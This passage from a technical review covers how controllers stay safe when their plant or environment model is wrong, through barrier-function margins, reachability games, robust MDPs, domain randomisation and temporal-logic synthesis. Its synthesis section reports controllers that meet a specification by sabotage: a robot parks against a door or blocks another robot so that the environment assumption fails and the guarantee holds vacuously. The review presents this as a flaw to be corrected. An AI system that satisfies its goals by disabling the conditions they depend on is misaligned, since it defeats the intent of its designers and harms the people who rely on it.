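| 0.02 | 97th smallest |
| 0.04 | 99th smallest, the largest recorded |
| 0.05 | No finite bound |

For normally distributed errors, aiming for 99% instead of 95% makes the bound about 30% wider, so a shift of 0.04 is tolerable. A shift of 0.05 uses up the whole permitted failure rate, and no amount of simulated data can compensate for it.

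That limit is easy to reach. By the earlier formula for such models, a difference of 0.001 per step allows a difference of 18% over runs of 200 steps. The method needs only the shift in the forecast errors, which can't be greater than the shift in the runs and may be much smaller. But measuring the shift in the errors requires runs from the real system, which engineers often don't have at the design stage.

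Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, applied the method to simulated drone swarms in which one drone may ignore its instructions. They acknowledge that the size of the shift is often not known exactly, and they let the designer choose it. The chosen size has the same role as the Lipschitz bound in ForeReach. The guarantee is valid if that size is large enough, but simulated data alone can't show that it is.

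### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

A less ambitious aim is to estimate how well a controller does on average in the real world. Simulated runs are cheap but biased, while real ones are unbiased but slow, because someone has to set up the scene and watch the robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined the two in a method called SureSim. They ran the controller in a few scenes both on the robot and in the simulator, and in many more scenes in the simulator only. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

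average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired scenes

For example, if the simulated average is 0.70 and the robot scores 0.10 lower than the simulator in the paired scenes, the estimate is 0.60. The paired difference corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is valid even if the simulator is poor, but its confidence interval is then wide.

The width of the interval depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies. A simulator whose scores are always 0.10 too high is as useful as a perfect one. If real and simulated scores vary equally, adding simulation can narrow the interval only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below that, the difference varies more than the real scores do, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator.

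Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and puts them on a plate or in a box. The arm scored 0 if it failed to grasp the object, 1 if it finished the task, and a score in between for partial success. One controller was a *diffusion policy*, a network that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The other was π₀, a large general-purpose robot model, which they had further trained on seven objects. Each test used 60 paired evaluations.

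| Controller and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. More simulations would have helped little, because uncertainty in the correction term limits how narrow the interval can get. Only more real trials or a better simulator can reduce that limit. For π₀ with four positions, the researchers reused their simulated objects to reach 50,000 simulations, but the interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

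The last row of the table shows how much a simulator's value depends on the question it is used to answer. The simulator correctly predicted that one starting position was harder than the others, and this accounted for much of its correlation with reality. When the researchers excluded that position, the simulator's results did not help predict which of the remaining attempts would go well.

SureSim's theorem requires all the scenes to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues gathered about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from a public collection of digital models. They removed models that had no real counterpart in category or shape, but nobody can be sure that the two sets match. The result is also only an average score, so a narrow interval around 0.60 doesn't show which objects the robot drops or whether it ever does something dangerous.

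## How can a controller be given a margin for model error?

Once engineers have a bound on the residual that they trust, they can design a controller that stays safe for every residual within it. If the braking car may decelerate at anything from 5 to 8 m/s², the controller plans for 5, and from 20 m/s it allows 50 m to stop instead of 35 m. The extra 15 m is the margin for model error.

The car is an easy case because weaker brakes are always worse. Most plants have no single worst residual. For example, a gust from the left pushes a car away from the left edge of its lane and towards the right edge, so whether it does harm depends on where the car is and what the controller does next.

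### A game against the worst residual

Reachability analysis deals with this by treating control as a game. At each step the controller picks a command u, and then an opponent picks a residual d from the uncertainty set. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance that the specification requires. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines the value of a state by

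V(x) = the smaller of g(x) and [max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d))]

V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the game starts in x and both sides play perfectly. If V(x) is at least zero, the controller can stay safe for ever, whatever the opponent does, by always choosing the u that gives the maximum in the equation. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes how to turn this into a safety filter. The filter lets the normal command through if even the worst next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise substitutes the maximising command.

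The plant xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ, from the earlier example of growing errors, shows how a larger uncertainty set shrinks the range of states from which a controller can guarantee safety. Suppose the state must stay between −10 and 10, the command must stay between −1 and 1, and every step adds a residual between −D and D. Near the upper limit, the best command is −1 and the worst residual is D, so the next state is 1.1x − 1 + D. This is no larger than x when x ≤ 10(1 − D). If x starts above that threshold and the residual stays at D, the excess grows by a tenth at every step until the state leaves the permitted range.

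| Largest residual D | Safe starting states |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 |
| 0.3 | −7 to 7 |
| 0.6 | −4 to 4 |
| 0.9 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.95 | None |

For D = 0.95 the formula gives a limit of 0.5, but the opponent can put the next state at least 0.95 away from zero whatever the command. So no starting state is safe, even though the controller can push harder than the residual.

The opponent in this game moves after seeing the command. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) calls this an informational advantage and notes that it makes the result conservative. Real tyre slip is not chosen to counter the command. But the guarantee covers every sequence of residuals within the bound, including systematic errors such as those from worn brakes.

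Solving the game, like other backward reachability calculations, is practical only for small models. A *predictive safety filter*, which Schoellig and colleagues also review, avoids solving the game by planning during operation. Before it passes on a command, it searches for a backup plan that would take the system to a small region already known to be safe. Engineers tighten the constraints on that plan to allow for model error. If the one-step error is 0.01 and L = 1.1, the earlier error bound means that the plan must clear every obstacle by an extra 0.16 at its tenth step. If feedback reduces L to 0.9, an extra 0.07 is enough.

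### How far a barrier function can fall

For barrier functions, the margin follows from a short calculation. Call the barrier function h, as most control papers do, and suppose that in the model the controller ensures

dh/dt ≥ −a·h

for some positive constant a. In the real plant, the state changes at a slightly different rate, and the difference has a size of at most D. If h changes by at most G for each unit that the state moves, this disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most G·D. The real plant therefore satisfies only the weaker condition

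dh/dt ≥ −a·h − G·D

At h = 0 the right-hand side is −G·D, so h can now drop below zero. Once h is negative, the term −a·h is positive and works against the disturbance. The two terms cancel at h = −G·D/a, so h can't fall any further. With a = 2, G = 1 and D = 0.3, the lowest possible value of h is −0.15. The engineer can add this margin in advance by applying the same design to h − 0.15. This new function can't fall below −0.15, so h never becomes negative.

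Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call a system *input-to-state safe* if it stays inside a set slightly larger than the safe one and the enlargement shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. They note that engineers had usually added a buffer to their safety limits without a way to calculate how large it should be.

The calculation needs a finite D, but Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which none exists, even for a small disturbance of the command. The plant is dx/dt = −x + x²u, and x must not exceed 2. In the model, x shrinks by itself, so the controller can do nothing. If a constant disturbance of 1 acts on the command, dx/dt becomes x² − x, and from x = 2 the state grows to infinity in less than 0.7 time units. The disturbance adds x² to dx/dt, so its effect grows with x and no finite D covers every state. Their solution is an extra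 command that pushes inwards hardest where the disturbance has the most effect, here u = −x². They prove that, with this command, a disturbance of size δ can take x no further than 2 + δ²/4, which is 2.25 for δ = 1.

### When the margin leaves no safe command

The calculation also assumes that the controller can act strongly enough to offset the model error. On the edge of the safe region defined by the braking car's barrier function, d − v²/16, the car avoids the obstacle only if the brakes deliver their full 8 m/s². If they may fall short by 3 m/s², the controller would have to command 11 m/s² to be sure of getting 8. The car can't do that, so no command satisfies the stronger condition.

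The controller could keep the car further from the obstacle by a constant margin, but this would have to be 15 m to be safe at 20 m/s, and it would apply even while parking. It is better to design the barrier function for the weaker brakes, as d − v²/10. When this function is zero, the car needs only 5 m/s² of real braking, which a command of 8 m/s² guarantees. This adds the same 15 m at 20 m/s, but only 3.75 m at 10 m/s and nothing at rest.

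If no such redesign is possible, designers often soften the constraint. Schoellig and colleagues write that strict constraints may be impossible to meet under uncertainty, or may make the controller too cautious. A *soft constraint* lets the controller break the limit by an amount called the *slack*, which carries a penalty. In convex optimisation problems, a high enough penalty ensures that the controller uses slack only when no permitted command exists. With a soft constraint, the controller always has a command to send, but the safety guarantee doesn't cover the steps on which it uses slack.

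### Constant and fading margins on a real truck

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) tested these ideas on a full-size truck without a trailer. In every run, the truck received the same recording of a lead vehicle braking hard from 16 m/s, so that the runs were comparable. The barrier function h was the gap to this vehicle minus a minimum safe gap, which depended on both vehicles' speeds and was 2 m at a standstill.

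A barrier-based controller without a margin kept h positive in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the road, because the truck's engine and brakes responded late and its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². When Alan and colleagues added the recorded difference to their simulation, the controller failed there too.

They set D to 4.5 m/s² and added an inward push of the kind Kolathaya and Ames propose, which gets stronger as a constant ε gets smaller. With this push, h provably never falls below −εD²/(4a), where a was 0.1 per second. Because a constant ε makes the truck hang back even when the gap is already large, they also tried an ε that grows exponentially with h, so that the push fades as the gap widens. In the fading version shown here, the push at h = 10 m is 8% of the push at h = 0.

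| Push | Guaranteed minimum of h | Lowest h on the road | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, strong (ε = 0.8) | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| Constant, weak (ε = 4) | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| Fading (ε = 0.8 at h = 0) | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |

The strong constant push doubled the truck's intended following gap of 25 m. In an earlier simulation study, *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021) point out that other drivers would probably cut into such a gap. The weak constant push and the fading push produced almost identical driving, but the fading push has a much stronger guarantee.

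Even that guarantee doesn't rule out a collision, because the required gap at a standstill is only 2 m and the theorem allows h to fall to −7 m. The best guarantee among the nine settings tested was −3.8 m, and that setting broke the safety requirement on the road. Five of the nine kept h above zero, but the evidence that they are safe comes from three runs per setting of one braking manoeuvre, which was also used to set the bound on the disturbance. The 2021 study suggests getting a proper guarantee by starting from a smaller safe set, so that the enlarged set lies within the original one.

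### Two experiments with a wrong model

Two simulation studies from 2026 tested how safety filters behave when the plant gradually departs from the model. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to approximate the game's value V, so it needs no grid over the states. In continuous time, V satisfies an equation that balances V's change over time against the effect of the best command and the worst disturbance. An earlier method, DeepReach, penalises errors in this balance equally in both directions, so its network often rates a state as safer than it is. ConDR instead trains the network to err on the safe side by a chosen amount ε.

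If the network achieves this everywhere, it still never overestimates V when a wrong model shifts the balance by at most ε. The shift is at most G·D, as in the barrier calculation, but G now measures how steeply V changes with the state.

The test problem was a chase between two aircraft. Whenever the network's estimate of V fell to zero or below, a filter took over from a controller that flew straight ahead. Givens and colleagues then made the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the fleeing aircraft slower by the same fraction, while the filter continued to use the original speeds. They tested networks with ε set to 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. In each case the collision rate stayed about the same until M roughly equalled ε, then rose. The network with no margin (ε = 0) failed almost as quickly as DeepReach.

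A margin of 0.05 therefore covered speed errors of about 5%, but this match depends on the units of the problem. For another plant, the engineer would have to work out G·D. The margin also made the filter less accurate, because the network classed more safe states as unsafe. The overlap between the network's unsafe region and the true one fell roughly in proportion to ε.

Errors in the network itself can also cause collisions. With ε = 0.02, correct speeds and starting states known to be safe, the filter prevented every collision with a simple pursuer when the model had three state variables. In a six-variable version of the chase, 2.1% of runs ended in a collision, and against a stronger pursuer 7.8% did. A perfect V would have prevented them all. The theorem assumes that the network meets the safe-side condition everywhere, but on the four systems tested, the network violated the basic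 version of that condition, which omits the margin, in 1% to 3% of sampled states.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) trained networks to represent a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car's dynamics, a basic driving policy and the barrier function. The car drove on a narrow track with obstacles. In an *integral* barrier function, the current command counts as part of the state, and the filter chooses how fast to change it. The filter can therefore respect the steering and motor limits exactly, even if the learned barrier is slightly wrong.

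Vamsi and colleagues counted a state as safe if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated in the learned model, kept the car clear for 1.5 seconds. The trained barrier function for obstacles was positive in 1.7% of unsafe test states, so they required it to be at least 0.2, the smallest value they tried that excluded every unsafe test state.

The filter was tested with a planner that repeatedly simulates 50 possible futures. On 200 new track layouts at 4 m/s, the planner alone hit something or left the track in 12 runs. With the filter, it never did either and finished about as often. A safety filter with the wrong model can be much worse than no filter. A conventional barrier filter, based on a simpler car model that ignores tyre slip, raised the number of unsafe runs from 12 to 70.

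They then reduced the friction between the tyres and the track, without changing any of the learned models, which all assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. They ran 16 layouts at each level:

| Friction coefficient | Unsafe runs, planner alone | Unsafe runs, with filter | Goals reached, planner alone | Goals reached, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

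The filter helped in these runs, but 16 layouts is a small sample. If the filter made no difference to safety, a gap at least as large as the one at 0.70 would still occur about 7% of the time. The margin of 0.2 was meant for errors in the learned barrier, and no calculation relates it to a given loss of friction. The filter uses soft constraints, and the share of steps with slack rose from 0.16% at normal friction to 1.4% and 1.0% at the two lower levels. At 6 m/s the front tyres reach their limit, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

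### Training across many simulators

Engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning often have no barrier function or value function to add a margin to, but they can vary the simulator. In *domain randomisation*, they draw new simulator parameters for each training episode. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) lists masses, shapes and scaling factors among the usual choices, plus textures, lighting and the field of view if the controller uses a camera. The controller isn't given these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works for most of them.

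The parameters normally stay fixed for a whole episode. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) explains that drawing new ones at every time step would make the controller robust mainly in an average sense. Doing so would hardly prepare a car for worn brakes, which are weak at every step.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) writes the aim as choosing the controller K that minimises

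average over θ of C(K, θ)

where θ stands for the simulator's parameters and C for the cost of running the controller with them. An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose that braking late saves 1 point on every drive but causes a crash, costing 50 points, on the 1% of drives with the weakest brakes. Late braking then gains half a point on average, so training favours it.

Most of the theory concerns linear plants with quadratic costs, where this problem can't arise because an unstable loop has an infinite cost. Any controller with a finite average cost must therefore stabilise practically every plant in the range. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives a training algorithm that keeps the loop stable and lowers the average cost over the sampled plants at every step. It leaves nonlinear systems, which include most robots, to future work. According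 to the 2025 paper on sample efficiency, it is also still poorly understood how to choose the range of parameters and how much mismatch with the real world the resulting controller can tolerate.

A controller that succeeds across the whole training range may fail just outside it. Suppose a car trains with brakes that deliver between 6 and 9 m/s², and learns to react 44 m before an obstacle when travelling at 20 m/s. At 6 m/s² it needs 43.3 m to stop, so it passes every test in the range. On the wet road, where the brakes deliver 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 28 km/h. The training results would be the same whether or not the car could stop in time at 5 m/s². The same problem arises for certifiers in regions without data.

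Random sampling can also miss failures within the range. If a crash happens only when five independent parameters are each in the worst tenth of their range, random sampling produces those conditions in about one episode in 100,000. *Adversarial training* searches for such cases. A second network chooses the disturbances and is rewarded when the controller does badly, so the two networks play an approximate version of the reachability game. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* notes that these methods need a simulator and a designer-specified set of disturbances, such as limited forces or model errors.

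Adversarial training concentrates on the worst cases it can find, but a trained opponent may not find the worst one. In ConDR's six-variable chase, the same filter had a collision rate of 2.1% against the simple pursuer and almost four times as many collisions against the stronger one. Testing only against the simple pursuer would therefore have understated the risk. Like domain randomisation, adversarial training also gives no information about disturbances outside the set that the designer chose.

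### Learning the residual during operation

A fixed bound has to cover the worst conditions engineers expect, so much of the margin is unnecessary under ordinary conditions. One remedy is to keep measuring the residual while the system runs. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the residual in each state and gives an error range, which is narrower near existing data. The method turns each state's range into a box of possible residuals and solves the reachability game against these boxes. As data accumulate, the boxes can shrink in states the robot has visited, which gives the controller more freedom there.

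The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes an experiment in which a quadrotor drone learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a single moving point. When the experimenters introduced a strong external disturbance, the drone retreated from it. The drone resisted disturbances with online learning but not without it. The safety controller takes over when the computed safe set requires it or when new measurements reduce confidence in the boxes.

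The statistical guarantee is weaker than a fixed bound that is known to hold. Each box is correct with a chosen probability at any single state, but the probability for a whole flight can be much lower, as with the one-step bounds from random trials. The Gaussian process also relies on an assumption about how smoothly the residual varies, which can't be confirmed in one region by measurements from another. The boxes describe the drone as it was when it collected the data, so if a propeller chips, they may be wrong until the drone has gathered enough new measurements. Until then, its safety depends on how quickly the confidence check responds.

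## How are controllers synthesised for an environment that is only partly known?

A bound on the residual suits a plant whose state changes smoothly. Other systems change in discrete steps, such as when a door opens, a message gets lost or a person steps into a robot's path. Engineers usually model these systems as a finite set of states with transitions between them. If they don't know exactly how the environment behaves, they can give each transition a range of probabilities or write an assumption about the environment in temporal logic.

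### Probabilities with error bars

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the actions. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching a goal from state s that any policy can achieve. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*

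V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. V is 1 at the goal and 0 in states from which the goal is out of reach, such as a crash. An algorithm sets the other values to zero and applies the equation repeatedly until they settle. The best action in each state is then the one that gives the maximum.

Engineers rarely have the exact probabilities that the equation requires. Suppose a delivery robot crossing a hall has an estimated crash probability of 0.002 per step. Over 100 steps, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. If the data show only that the rate per step lies between 0.001 and 0.003, the probability over 100 steps could be anywhere from about 9.5% to 26%.

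A *robust MDP* replaces each list of probabilities with a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible lists. In an *interval MDP*, the set contains every list that keeps each probability between a lower and an upper limit. The survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the resulting problem as a game against an imaginary opponent called *nature*, which picks the worst list p in the set:

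V(s) = max over a of [min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′)]

This has the same form as the reachability game, with probabilities in place of residuals.

When each probability is known only to lie within an interval, the worst case is easy to compute. Suppose a step can end in a crash (value 0, probability 0.05 to 0.15), a delay (value 0.5, probability 0.10 to 0.30) or the goal (value 1, probability 0.60 to 0.80). The algorithm first gives each outcome its lower limit, which uses up 0.75. It then assigns the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcomes first. The crash gets 0.10, which brings it to its upper limit, and the delay gets the last 0.15. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60, which give an expected value of 0.725. The midpoints would give 0.80.

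A robust policy can differ from the one that looks best on average. Suppose the robot could also use a corridor of the same length, where engineers have measured the crash rate much more precisely:

| Route | Crash probability per step | Over 100 steps, by the midpoint | Over 100 steps, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.001 to 0.003 | 18.1% | 26.0% |
| Corridor | 0.0021 to 0.0023 | 19.8% | 20.6% |

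The ordinary method picks the hall and the robust method picks the corridor. If the hall's true rate is 0.001, choosing the corridor roughly doubles the risk.

The game lets nature change its probabilities at every visit to a state, although a permanently slippery floor would keep them fixed. Suilen and colleagues report that this freedom does not change the worst case, provided that nature chooses independently for each state and action. In the hall, for example, nature can do no worse than choose 0.003 every time.

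### Where the intervals come from

Suppose the robot has taken an action N times in some state, and k of these attempts ended in a crash. The estimated probability is k/N. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a standard way to turn this into an interval with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which puts each limit at a distance of

√(ln(2/γ) / (2N))

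from the estimate. Here γ is the permitted probability that the interval misses the true value. With 20 crashes in 10,000 attempts and γ = 0.05, the distance is 0.0136, so the crash rate could be as high as 0.0156. Over 100 steps, that allows a crash probability of 79%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives very loose bounds for rare events. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) mentions the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which uses the exact binomial distribution. For the same data, this interval runs from about 0.00122 to 0.00309, or a probability of between 12% and 27% over 100 steps.

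The guarantee for a whole model requires every interval to be right, so engineers divide the permitted failure probability among the intervals. If a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the permitted failure probability is 5%, each interval gets 0.005%. This makes every Hoeffding interval 1.7 times as wide as it would be if it were allowed the full 5%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an interval MDP with a bound computed directly from the results of whole runs. In a larger grid world, the interval method became substantially more conservative, while the direct bound stayed about as close to the measured safety as it had been in the smaller one.

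Probability intervals also arise when engineers divide a continuous system into cells, because the chance of reaching the next cell varies between states in the same cell. *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (Ten Voorde, 2024) used this method to synthesise a controller from a neural network that had learned how a pendulum on a cart moves. The guarantees cover the network's predictions, and Ten Voorde could only test by experiment how well the guarantees carried over to the cart and pendulum themselves.

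For general temporal-logic tasks, most methods also assume that engineers know which jumps between states are possible. If a fire shutter can drop across the hall but the model has no state for this, the probability intervals don't account for it. Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed. Suilen and colleagues therefore offer intervals that widen again when new data conflict with old. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, design alarms for intervals that turn out to be wrong.

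### The price of independent worst cases

Choosing the worst-case probabilities separately in each state can make the result far too pessimistic. Suppose a drone needs a west wind on its first leg and an east wind on its second. On each leg, the wind blows from the west with the same unknown probability θ, and otherwise from the east. The probability of success estimated from the data is 0.4 to 0.6 for the first leg and 0.3 to 0.5 for the second.

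An interval MDP lets the success probability of each leg take its lowest value independently, so it guarantees only a 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 probability of success on both legs. But no single θ gives both of these values. The first leg's interval puts θ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second's puts it between 0.5 and 0.7, so θ must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of success on both legs is θ(1 − θ), which is therefore at least 0.24.

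Independence also means that the controller can't learn from experience. If θ is the same everywhere, a drone that has met mostly west winds can expect more of them and plan accordingly. If nature may choose a new θ in each state, what happened in one state gives no information about the others. According to Suilen and colleagues, a policy therefore needs no memory when the choices are independent, but the best policy may depend on the whole history when they are linked.

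Engineers accept the pessimism because it makes policies easier to evaluate. When nature chooses independently in each state from a convex set, such as an interval, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time. If nature's choices in different states can depend on one another, evaluation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

Schnitzer and colleagues propose a compromise for systems where engineers know the formulas that link the probabilities, but not the values of the parameters in them. They first pool the data from jumps that share a formula and compute an interval for each formula. They then find all parameter values that fit every interval, and compute the worst case when each state can have different values from this smaller set. In the wind example, θ could be 0.5 on the first leg and 0.6 on the second, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. That is still below the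 true minimum of 0.24, but much closer to it than 0.12.

The tests used standard benchmark models, including a Mars rover with up to 1.7 million states that communicates over two unreliable channels. From the same data, the method gave substantially tighter results than ordinary intervals. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) also reduces the data needed, but does so by describing the state with several variables and learning smaller distributions for them separately.

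The formulas are another assumption, which data can sometimes refute. If the second leg's success probability had been only 0.1 to 0.3, θ would have to be at least 0.7 there and at most 0.6 on the first leg. No single value fits both, so the wind probably differs between the legs. If the formulas are right, the probability of such a contradiction is at most the permitted failure rate. Separate intervals would not have revealed the problem. However, wrong formulas can still fit all the data by chance, and the tighter guarantee may then be false, like the one ForeReach gave from a false Lipschitz bound.

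### Assumptions in temporal logic

Often nobody can put even a rough probability on an event, such as when a person will next open a door. Synthesis from temporal logic can use an assumption instead. The controller has to satisfy

A → G

which means that if the environment keeps assumption A, the system delivers guarantee G. For a robot that carries parcels through a door, A and G might be:

- A: the door never closes while the robot is in the doorway, and it opens again and again.
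- G: the robot never drives into the closed door, and it delivers to the next room again and again.

Without the assumption that the door keeps opening, no controller could guarantee a delivery, and the algorithm would report that the task is impossible.

A false "if" part makes the whole formula true, which is the same problem as in the language models' formula about manual override. Suppose someone pushes the door shut while the robot is in the doorway. The assumption is now false for the whole run, so the robot satisfies the formula whatever it does next, even if it rams the door or never delivers another parcel.

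*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at the same time. When the 101st plane appears, the synthesised controller may stop serving any of them. The synthesis algorithm does not favour better behaviour in this case, and may even choose the worse behaviour because it needs a smaller circuit.

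The controller can also make the assumption A false. If the door opens towards the robot, the robot can park against it for ever. The door then never opens, so A is false and the robot satisfies A → G without delivering anything.

Existing synthesis tools can produce controllers that satisfy a specification by making its assumption about the environment false. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) gave the synthesis tool slugs a maze of six cells with two robots. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two corners, assuming that the other robot would keep visiting the other two. Both had to pass through the same two middle cells. The controller slugs produced made its robot wait for the other one to leave its corner, then move into that corner and stay there. If the other robot didn't set off at once, the controlled robot parked in the middle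 instead. In both cases the other robot could no longer keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption was false and the controller was formally correct.

### Making small violations cause small failures

Bloem and colleagues want a synthesised system to do more than satisfy A → G. It should also satisfy the guarantee as far as it can after the assumption has failed, keep trying when it can't force success, and help the environment satisfy the assumption where possible. They reviewed the methods available in 2014 and found that each fell short on at least one of these aims.

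Some methods make the full guarantee hold under more conditions. A *k-resilient* controller still meets G if the environment breaks its "always" assumptions at most k times between quiet periods long enough for the system to recover. With k = 1, the robot could back out after the door closes on it, wait and carry on.

*Robust synthesis* instead lets the controller break its guarantees, but only in proportion to how badly the environment breaks its assumptions. The designer chooses how to measure violations, such as by counting the time steps in which a condition fails. The algorithm then looks for a controller with the lowest worst-case ratio of guarantee violations to assumption violations. If the ratio is 2 and the door closes on the robot during three time steps, the robot may break its guarantee in up to about six. A controller that permanently stopped meeting its guarantee would have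 an unlimited ratio, so the method rejects it.

Counting the steps in which a condition is violated works for "always" conditions but not for "again and again" conditions. A robot that has not delivered for an hour may still deliver later, so it has not definitely violated the condition at any step. A count also ignores how much harm each violation does, so a step in which the robot pushes against a person counts the same as one in which it scrapes the door. Bloem and colleagues add that these methods optimise only the worst case, so the controller may do less than it could when people are more helpful.

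### Forbidding sabotage

Many synthesis tools, including slugs, accept specifications in a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), where assumptions and guarantees consist of "always" and "again and again" conditions. GR(1) partly protects against sabotage, because the system must keep its "always" guarantees at least until the environment breaks an "always" assumption. The robot therefore can't ram the door today and excuse it by making A false tomorrow. But it can still park against the door, because then neither side breaks an "always" condition.

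Majumdar and colleagues also require *non-conflictingness*, which means that at every point in every run, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its "again and again" assumptions. The robot may stand in front of the door for a while, but it may not adopt a plan that prevents the door from ever opening again.

This requirement can't be written into G, because it concerns what could still happen, and a temporal formula of this kind is evaluated on one run at a time. A run in which the door stays shut looks the same whether or not it could have opened. Majumdar and colleagues changed the algorithm instead. Theirs refines sets of states in four nested loops, where the usual GR(1) method uses three, but the computing time of both grows at most with the square of the number of states. In the maze, their controller makes its robot wait until the other robot has passed through the middle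 and reached its corner, then sends its own robot through, and both robots keep visiting their targets.

If the environment satisfies its assumption A whenever the controller leaves it able to, both A and the guarantee G hold. The method doesn't help if people leave the door shut for other reasons. It also rejects tasks that a controller can "solve" only by sabotage, which is useful for the designer to know. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) goes further by defining a hierarchy of levels of cooperation, including levels at which the system can't enforce the guarantee but still meets it for some behaviour of the environment.

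### How much deviation can a finished controller tolerate?

Another approach takes a finished controller and finds which departures from the assumed environment it tolerates. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, compute this exactly for finite-state systems and "always" specifications. They describe a deviation as a set of extra transitions in the environment model, such as "the door closes while the robot is in the doorway". Their tool returns every set of extra transitions that leaves the system safe and can't be enlarged without making it unsafe. There can be several such sets, because two deviations may be harmless separately but dangerous together.

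Two case studies are the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design faults caused overdoses, some of them fatal, and its predecessor, the Therac-20. The specification is that the machine never fires an X-ray beam unless a component called the flattener is in place. Both machines meet it if the nurse chooses a beam, presses "enter", waits for the "beam ready" message and then fires, so an ordinary proof doesn't reveal a difference between them.

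The tool found that the Therac-20 tolerates strictly more than the Therac-25. The Therac-20 stays safe if the nurse selects the electron beam, moves the cursor back up and changes the selection to X-ray. On the Therac-25, the nurse could then fire the beam before the flattener had turned into place. This fault caused real overdoses, and hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 prevented it. When Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the modelled software to ignore the keyboard until the flattener was in position, the Therac-25 became as tolerant as the Therac-20.

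The tool found the fatal sequence of keys by itself, because it considers every possible extra jump between the model's states. However, it can't add new states or actions, so the model had to include the cursor key from the start. Meira-Góes and colleagues built the model from an account of the accidents. In the worst case, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model.

In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter changes under which every run still meets an STL specification. They call this set intractable to compute for a neural network that controls a continuous system, and search instead for the smallest change that breaks the specification.

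Their search has two layers. The upper layer proposes changes to the simulator, such as a heavier cart or stronger wind. For each change, the lower layer looks for a run that violates the specification. They also tried measuring how similar the worst run under the changed conditions is to the worst run under normal ones, and directing the upper layer towards changes that make the two runs differ. This was based on the idea that a trained controller fits its training conditions too closely.

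They compared this with existing tools that search for the change and the run together. Each method had about 10,000 simulations per attempt and three attempts on each of six simulated systems. The table gives the smallest violating change that each method found, measured as a distance after putting the parameters on a common scale:

| System | Existing tool | Two layers | Two layers with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
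| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | None found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
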